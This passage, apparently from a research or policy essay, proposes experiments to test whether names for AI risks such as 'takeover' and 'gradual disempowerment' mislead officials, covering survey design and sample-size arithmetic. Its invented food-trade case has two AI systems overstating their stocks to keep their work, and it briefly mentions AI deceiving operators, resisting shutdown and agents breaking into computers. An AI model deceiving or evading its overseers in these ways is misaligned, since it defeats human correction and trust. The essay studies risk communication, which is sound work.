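| Rogue AI | A machine turned on its makers | How developers trained, tested and released it | Argument |
| Existential risk | Only extinction counts | Slow decline and disasters short of extinction | Argument; experiments found no distraction from immediate harms |
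| Takeover | AI systems seize power suddenly | Slow seizures, and handovers that people approve | Argument |
| Gradual disempowerment | Everyone loses power slowly | Deceptive AI, rapid change and the people who gain power | Argument |
| Loss of control | There is one agreed kind of failure | The difference between a brief malfunction and a permanent loss | Textual analysis |
| Superintelligence | Everyone means the same technology | Conflicting uses, some of which may cover existing AI | Textual analysis |
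| Killer robots | Frightening machines require a ban | The narrower demand for human involvement in decisions to kill | Experiment, which found little or no effect on support |
| Slow takeoff | Powerful AI is far away | A smooth climb may bring it sooner | Argument and personal accounts |
| Hallucination | The system normally perceives the truth | The same process produces true and false statements | Argument |

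## How a vocabulary for AI risk could be tested

To check whether a name for an AI risk misleads people, researchers can use the same methods they have used to test the probability words in climate reports and the wording of storm warnings. In both cases, the public often misunderstood terms that experts had used for years.

Researchers could start by interviewing officials about what each term means to them, and then find out which remedies people associate with it. They could then run an experiment that describes the same case to everyone and changes only the name. Finally, they could repeat the experiment with opposing frames, with officials, and after a delay of several weeks.

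### What people take a term to mean

An interviewer could ask an official to explain "loss of control", give an example and name something that would not count. The interviewer could then describe the blackout and the five-year handover and ask whether each qualifies. Twenty or thirty interviews can uncover readings of the term that researchers hadn't thought of, though they are too few to show how common each reading is. Wier (2026) uses a similar design to study asteroid risk, interviewing asteroid experts and emergency managers and giving the public a questionnaire.

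To test whether names matter once they are written into law, researchers would have to interview the people who apply the law. They could give company lawyers and state regulators the same ten incidents and ask which ones a developer must report under California's SB 53. If nearly everyone agreed, the law's failure to define "loss of control" would matter little, but if they disagreed, what a company reports would depend on whom it asks for advice.

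Studies of the IPCC's reports show that readers can understand probability words very differently from how the writers meant them. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people, mostly students, to read 13 sentences taken or adapted from an IPCC report and estimate the probability the writers had in mind.

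A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean a probability below 70%. When the sentences gave probabilities only in words, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so the typical reader did not distinguish between the two terms.

Giving people the official definitions helped only a little. Some participants could open the IPCC's table of meanings at any time. For the four main terms, the ranges they gave fell entirely within the guidelines 13.5% of the time, compared with 6.1% for people who never saw the table. Printing the numbers beside the word in every sentence worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the guidelines from 53% to 41%.

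*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a later study that found the same problem beyond American students, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean a probability of around 70%, according to Fordham University, and adding numbers to the terms doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme ones.

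Budescu also tried changing the definitions to fit the readers. The researchers based new ranges on Americans' everyday understanding of the four terms, then checked them against answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of those answers were consistent with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones.

Defining "loss of control" in a glossary or an appendix may therefore do little to change how officials read it. Writers would do better to put a short definition beside the term and, where they can, choose one close to what readers already assume.

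### Matching remedies to names

In a norming study, people who are not in the main experiment say which remedy seems to fit which name. Without one, researchers have to guess. In the dispute over the crime experiments, the direction of a result depended on how Thibodeau and colleagues classified neighborhood watch programs. People had come to see those programs differently within a few years.

Researchers could give about 250 people a list of 15 remedies and ask them to match each one to "takeover", "gradual disempowerment", "loss of control" or none of these. They would drop any remedy that people matched inconsistently. They should also ask specialists, who may match the remedies differently, and collect both sets of answers shortly before the main experiment.

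The matching would also test the view that a name determines which remedy people choose. If people matched remedies to "gradual disempowerment" no better than chance, the phrase would be unlikely to steer them toward any particular remedy. Matching better than chance would be weaker evidence for the view, because people can make a connection when asked that they would never make on their own.

### One experiment in full

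The case of the country that hands its food trade to AI suits this experiment because each name fits part of it. Everyone would read the same text, apart from the name:

> Experts have asked the government to prepare for the following risk from AI, which they call "takeover". A country lets AI systems buy, ship and store its food. Managers and ministers approve every extension of the systems' role. The systems handle a third of the trade after three years and nearly all of it after four. In the second year, an audit finds that people check fewer than 2 contracts in 100. In the third year, two systems overstate their stocks so that their companies keep the work. In the fourth year, the government orders all the systems to stop. They stop, but few people still know how to do the work, and deliveries fall by half within a week. The government turns the systems back on. Training enough people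 to replace them would take about three years.

Researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups. The opening sentence of the text they read would name the risk as "takeover" for one group, "gradual disempowerment" for another and "loss of control" for a third. For the fourth, it would end after "risk from AI", without a name. The name comes at the start because, in the crime experiments, a metaphor at the end of the report had no effect.

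Participants would then rank six remedies, shown in random order and without the text in front of them:

- test AI systems for deception before anyone may use them;
- require an off switch that works at once;
- require companies to keep enough trained staff to do the work without AI;
- limit the share of an essential service that AI may handle;
- prepare an emergency plan for failures of AI systems;
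- make no new rules for now.

The main result would be the share of people who rank testing or the off switch first. If the name affects which remedy people choose, that share should be higher for "takeover" than for "gradual disempowerment". None of the remedies repeats a word from the names, because people in the metaphor experiments tended to choose remedies worded like the problem.

The list of remedies includes an off switch partly to check whether a name misleads people, since the systems in the story obeyed the order to stop. If the name "takeover" made more people choose the off switch, it would have led them to a remedy that does not fit the case. "Gradual disempowerment" would also have misled people if it made them rank testing for deception lower, since two of the systems lied.

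To measure perceived efficacy, researchers would ask participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agree with three statements: that something could prevent a case like this, that their top-ranked remedy would work, and that those responsible for the remedy could carry it out. Researchers would also ask how serious the risk is, because a name could change only how serious the risk seems.

Five comprehension questions would test whether the name had distorted how people understood the text. Each would have three possible answers, so someone guessing every time would get about 1.7 right on average.

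| Question | Correct answer | Mistake that the name might cause |
|---|---|---|
| Who extended the AI systems' role? | Managers and ministers | The systems themselves ("takeover") |
| Did any AI system deceive people? | Yes, two did | No ("gradual disempowerment") |
| When did AI take on most of the trade? | In the fourth year | Evenly over four years ("gradual disempowerment") |
| What did the systems do when ordered to stop? | They stopped | They refused ("takeover", "loss of control") |
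| How soon could people do the work again? | In about three years | Never ("takeover", "loss of control") or within weeks ("gradual disempowerment") |

A study of hurricane warnings shows why it helps to measure accuracy and persuasion together. Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, showed about 4,000 residents of US coastal states either the traditional scale, which is based on wind, or a new one that also reflects rain and storm surge. People who saw the new scale were better at identifying a storm's main hazard. They were also more willing to evacuate when rain or surge put the storm at least two categories higher on the new scale. A scale that was only more frightening could have raised willingness to evacuate for every storm, including those people could safely sit out.

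The same reasoning applies to names for AI risk. If "takeover" changed the ranking but caused no extra mistakes, it might only have drawn attention to a real part of the case. A misleading name would cause extra mistakes and also shift readers toward remedies that fit the case less well. The group that read no name is needed to judge whether a name changes perceived efficacy. If its members were as pessimistic as those who read "gradual disempowerment", the phrase would not be what made people feel helpless.

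### How many people it would take

Power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided 5% test, which means that a name with no effect would still appear to have one, in either direction, 5% of the time. The number of people needed in each arm is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group expected to choose a particular kind of remedy. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power, and together they make the first term about 7.85.

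Suppose that 55% of one group and 50% of the other rank testing or the off switch first. Researchers would then need 7.85 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or 1,562 people per group. A slightly stricter version of the formula gives 1,565, so they should plan for about 1,570. Halving the difference between the groups roughly quadruples the number of people required. If the shares were 75% and 55%, researchers would need only about 85 people per group.

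The five-point case is the best one to plan for, because the crime experiments suggest a shift of about that size, as a best estimate, when people choose from a list. An experiment with 1,570 people per arm could also detect a difference in perceived efficacy of about 0.1 standard deviations. If it found no difference at all in the rankings, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points either way, which would rule out most effects that would interest a campaigner.

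Comparing several names requires a larger sample. Four arms make six possible pairs, and if no name had any effect, testing every pair at the 5% threshold would still produce at least one false positive about 20% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The table shows how much this increases the sample needed to detect a difference between 55% and 50%.

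| Comparison | Threshold for each pair | People per arm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Takeover" with "gradual disempowerment" | 5% | 1,570 | 3,140 in two arms |
| Each of the three names with no name | 1.67% | 2,090 | 8,360 in four arms |
| All six pairs | 0.83% | 2,410 | 9,640 in four arms |

Researchers with funding for 6,000 participants could still run all four arms if they chose one main comparison in advance and treated the rest as exploratory. The obvious choice is "takeover" against "gradual disempowerment", because the dispute over remedies is mostly about those two.

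### Opposing frames, officials and delay

Officials usually hear competing names for a problem, so in a second experiment, half the participants would also read a short reply from someone who calls the same case by the other name and explains why. Researchers would then compare the effect of the first name with and without the reply.

Researchers need far more people to show that an effect has shrunk than to show that it exists. Even if the reply completely removed a five-point effect, they would need about 3,130 people in each of four groups, or more than 12,500 in all. Running this experiment would be wasteful unless the simpler one had already found an effect that a reply could remove.

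Recruiting enough officials is difficult. An experiment with 300 officials, split evenly between two arms, could reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more. With four arms, the minimum would rise to about 23 points. Even the childcare survey of state legislators produced only 623 usable responses, enough to detect a difference of about 11 points between two arms. The email experiment on AI reached far more offices but measured only clicks.

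A survey of 300 officials could confirm or rule out an effect as large as the first crime experiments found. If it found nothing, a five-point effect would still be quite possible. To detect an effect that small, several teams could ask the same questions and pool their results, or researchers could recruit legislative aides, who are more numerous and often draft the policy options.

Another approach is to watch professionals work with new words, as the US National Weather Service did in 2016. *Improving National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration Communication of Hazardous Weather*, from the service's parent agency, describes a three-week exercise in which forecasters issued warnings for past and live storms under three alternative systems. Emergency managers logged what they would do in response, such as sounding sirens, and broadcasters recorded mock news segments.

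The exercise showed that forecasters were so used to the old terms that they had trouble applying the new ones, and that emergency managers and broadcasters relied more on graphics than on text. A questionnaire could easily miss both findings.

A test for AI could ask teams of aides to spend an afternoon drafting a memo of options for a minister. Half the teams would see the risk under one name and half under another, and coders who did not know which name a team had seen would count the remedies. This would test the suggestion from the crime experiments that a name matters most while people are still thinking of options. With 30 teams on each side, though, the exercise could reliably detect only a difference of about 36 points or more, so it would be better at showing how a name works than at measuring its effect.

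Researchers should also contact participants about four weeks later and, without repeating the name, ask them to rank the remedies again. If 30% did not reply, researchers would need to start with about 2,250 people per arm to end up with 1,570. A longer version could send people a short weekly briefing that always used the same name. This would address the objection that words influence people slowly, which a single reading session cannot test.

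### What happens to a word after the test

A word can do well in a test and still never come into use. The Weather Service has used the terms "watch", "warning" and "advisory" in various forms since the 1950s. A watch means a serious hazard is possible, a warning means a dangerous one is imminent or under way, and an advisory means a less serious one is imminent or under way. According to NOAA, the Weather Service began reviewing these terms in 2014, starting with 20 focus groups of forecasters, emergency managers, journalists and members of the public.

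In early 2018 the agency surveyed nearly 9,500 people about six kinds of hazard. Participants matched terms to definitions by choosing from three answers, so guessing would have scored 33.3%. They understood the terms poorly for many hazards, and understood "advisory" least. The word doesn't indicate how certain or severe a hazard is, and many people mistook the three terms for steps on one scale.

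The agency also tested four alternative systems by asking people what they would do as an imagined storm developed. "Notice" did better than "watch". "Level Orange Warning" and "Level Red Warning" produced a clearer change in what people said they would do than "advisory" and "warning" did, and "emergency" worked best for the most urgent events.

But the old words had a practical advantage, because other organizations had built them into their rules. The agency had asked more than 4,500 people in 32 sectors, including schools, utilities and insurers, how far their laws, contracts and procedures depended on the three terms. "Warning" was the most firmly established. More than 80% of the organizations said they could adapt with at least a year's notice, though the sample was not representative.

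The National Weather Service chose a smaller change than its best-scoring alternative. In *NWS Advances Major Changes to Hazard Messaging Headlines*, it announced a plan to replace "advisory" with plain-language headlines and keep "watch" and "warning". In *Soliciting Comments on Transition to Plain Language Headlines within NWS Alerting System* (2023), it cited the documented confusion over "advisory" and said the change would come no earlier than 2025.

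In October 2024 the agency also renamed its "wind chill warning" an "extreme cold warning", because people thought extreme cold was dangerous only with wind, as ForecastWatch's *NWS Changes Winter Weather Headlines* explains. A new name for an AI risk would be most justified in a similar case, where researchers know which mistake the old name encourages and can check whether the new one reduces it.

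Astronomers changed their wording without such a check. The Torino scale rates the danger from an asteroid or comet from 0 to 10, and its original version, adopted in 1999, described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". That phrase sometimes alarmed the public more than astronomers had expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming*. The revised scale says "meriting attention by astronomers" instead. MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* reports that the calculations stayed the same and that the revision followed nearly a year of consultation with astronomers, but it mentions no experiment on the public.

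The new wording was tested in January 2025, when the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3. Its estimated chance of hitting Earth in 2032 peaked at 3.1% in February and then fell almost to zero. Borzych (2025) reviewed the response for NASA in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* and found that most coverage was factual and not sensationalist. The wording may have helped, but so may the space agencies' frequent explanations, and nobody knows how the press would have covered the same asteroid under the old scale.

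Careful wording can also disappear when other people repeat it. Universe Today's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Was Earth's First Real-Life Defense Test* lists level 3 as "Concerning" and level 4 as "Threatening", restoring an idea that astronomers had removed 20 years earlier. A test of AI names could account for this by having participants summarize the case for a colleague and giving the summaries to new participants. If participants summarized "gradual disempowerment" as "robots taking our jobs", the original term's accuracy would be of little use.

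### How a test can mislead

A large study of language about AI shows several ways a test can go wrong. The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises advocates on communication, collected data from 8,255 people between 2022 and 2024 and published the results in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Of these people, 7,867 took part in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, and the others in interviews, focus groups and a pilot survey. In the experiments, some people read a short message about AI and others read none, then all answered questions.

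The effects were modest. In the methods supplement, the FrameWorks Institute reports differences of up to about 7 points on 100-point scales between people who read a message and people who read nothing. Comparing AI to an amplifier of society's biases reduced agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4 points. A message saying that AI "echoes" those biases increased agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75 points, which was not statistically significant. A version saying that AI echoes the interests of powerful people increased it by 6.5 points.

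Both messages contained the word "echo", so that last result doesn't show that the word was effective. If the difference between the messages is real, it comes from the added claim about power. The theme changed along with the wording, as it does in most studies of messages about AI.

The institute's third experiment included two messages that were nearly identical, except that one was about echoing bias and the other about amplifying it. Comparing them directly would have been a better test because it would have come close to isolating the effect of a metaphor, but the institute published only comparisons of each message with no message.

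The experiments also tested many messages on small groups. The third divided 3,379 people among 14 messages and a control group, or about 225 each. For a yes-or-no choice, comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more. The institute counted any result with a p-value below 0.05 as significant and mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. If 14 useless messages were tried on five outcomes, an average of three or four of the 70 comparisons would pass that threshold by chance.

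A sponsor's aims can affect which results people hear about. The institute wanted messages that would build support for regulating AI and using it in the public interest, and it chose what to test with advice from experts and its project partners. Its questionnaires covered support for policies and, at least in the first experiment, confidence that government, companies and society could reduce bias in AI, but the published charts show only what people believed about AI. The confidence questions are still among the best available for testing names, because they measure confidence in government and in companies separately. The institute also published the full text of its messages, so others can repeat the work.

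A sponsor who wants people to fear takeover and one who wants them to worry about jobs would probably write different cases and lists of remedies. The best protection against this bias is for people who disagree to design the experiment together, register their predictions and agree to publish the results for every arm.

Invented cases cause a related problem, because whoever writes a case about AI decides which remedies would have worked. The Weather Service could use past storms, so it knew what people should have done. In the food case the systems obey the order to stop, which makes the off switch look useless, but a writer more worried about takeover could have had them refuse. Researchers should use several cases by writers with different views, including a real event such as the Hugging Face break-in, because an effect that appeared in only one case would more likely come from the details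 of that case than from the name.

Choosing the word that persuades best is a tempting mistake. The FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that AI is not conscious as humans are. The institute acknowledges that this definition leaves out technical detail but keeps it because it "proved effective". In interviews and focus groups, people who had feared that AI might take over seemed reassured to read that it isn't conscious. The institute considers this a benefit because it pushes "existential fears" into the background.

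An AI system would not need to be conscious to deceive its operators or resist a shutdown. The statement that AI is not conscious may be true, but it reassured people about a danger that does not depend on consciousness. A study that measured only whether people became calmer and more interested in regulation would count the statement as a success. Asking them whether an unconscious system could escape human control might have shown that the wording had misled them.

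Comprehension questions can have their own bias, because someone has to decide which answers are correct. The institute's list of misconceptions included "AI does not need human input". That statement was easier to call false in 2022 than after AI agents had broken into another company's computers on their own initiative. In the food case, by contrast, the answers are in the text, so people with opposing views of AI can agree on the scoring.

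To avoid favoring persuasive names over accurate ones, researchers could decide in advance to reject any name that causes more mistakes than using no name. They would then compare how much attention the remaining names attract and how confident they make policymakers that something can be done. But more confidence would not always be better. Nobody yet has a concrete plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so an official who reads an accurate account and doubts that any remedy would work may have understood it correctly.
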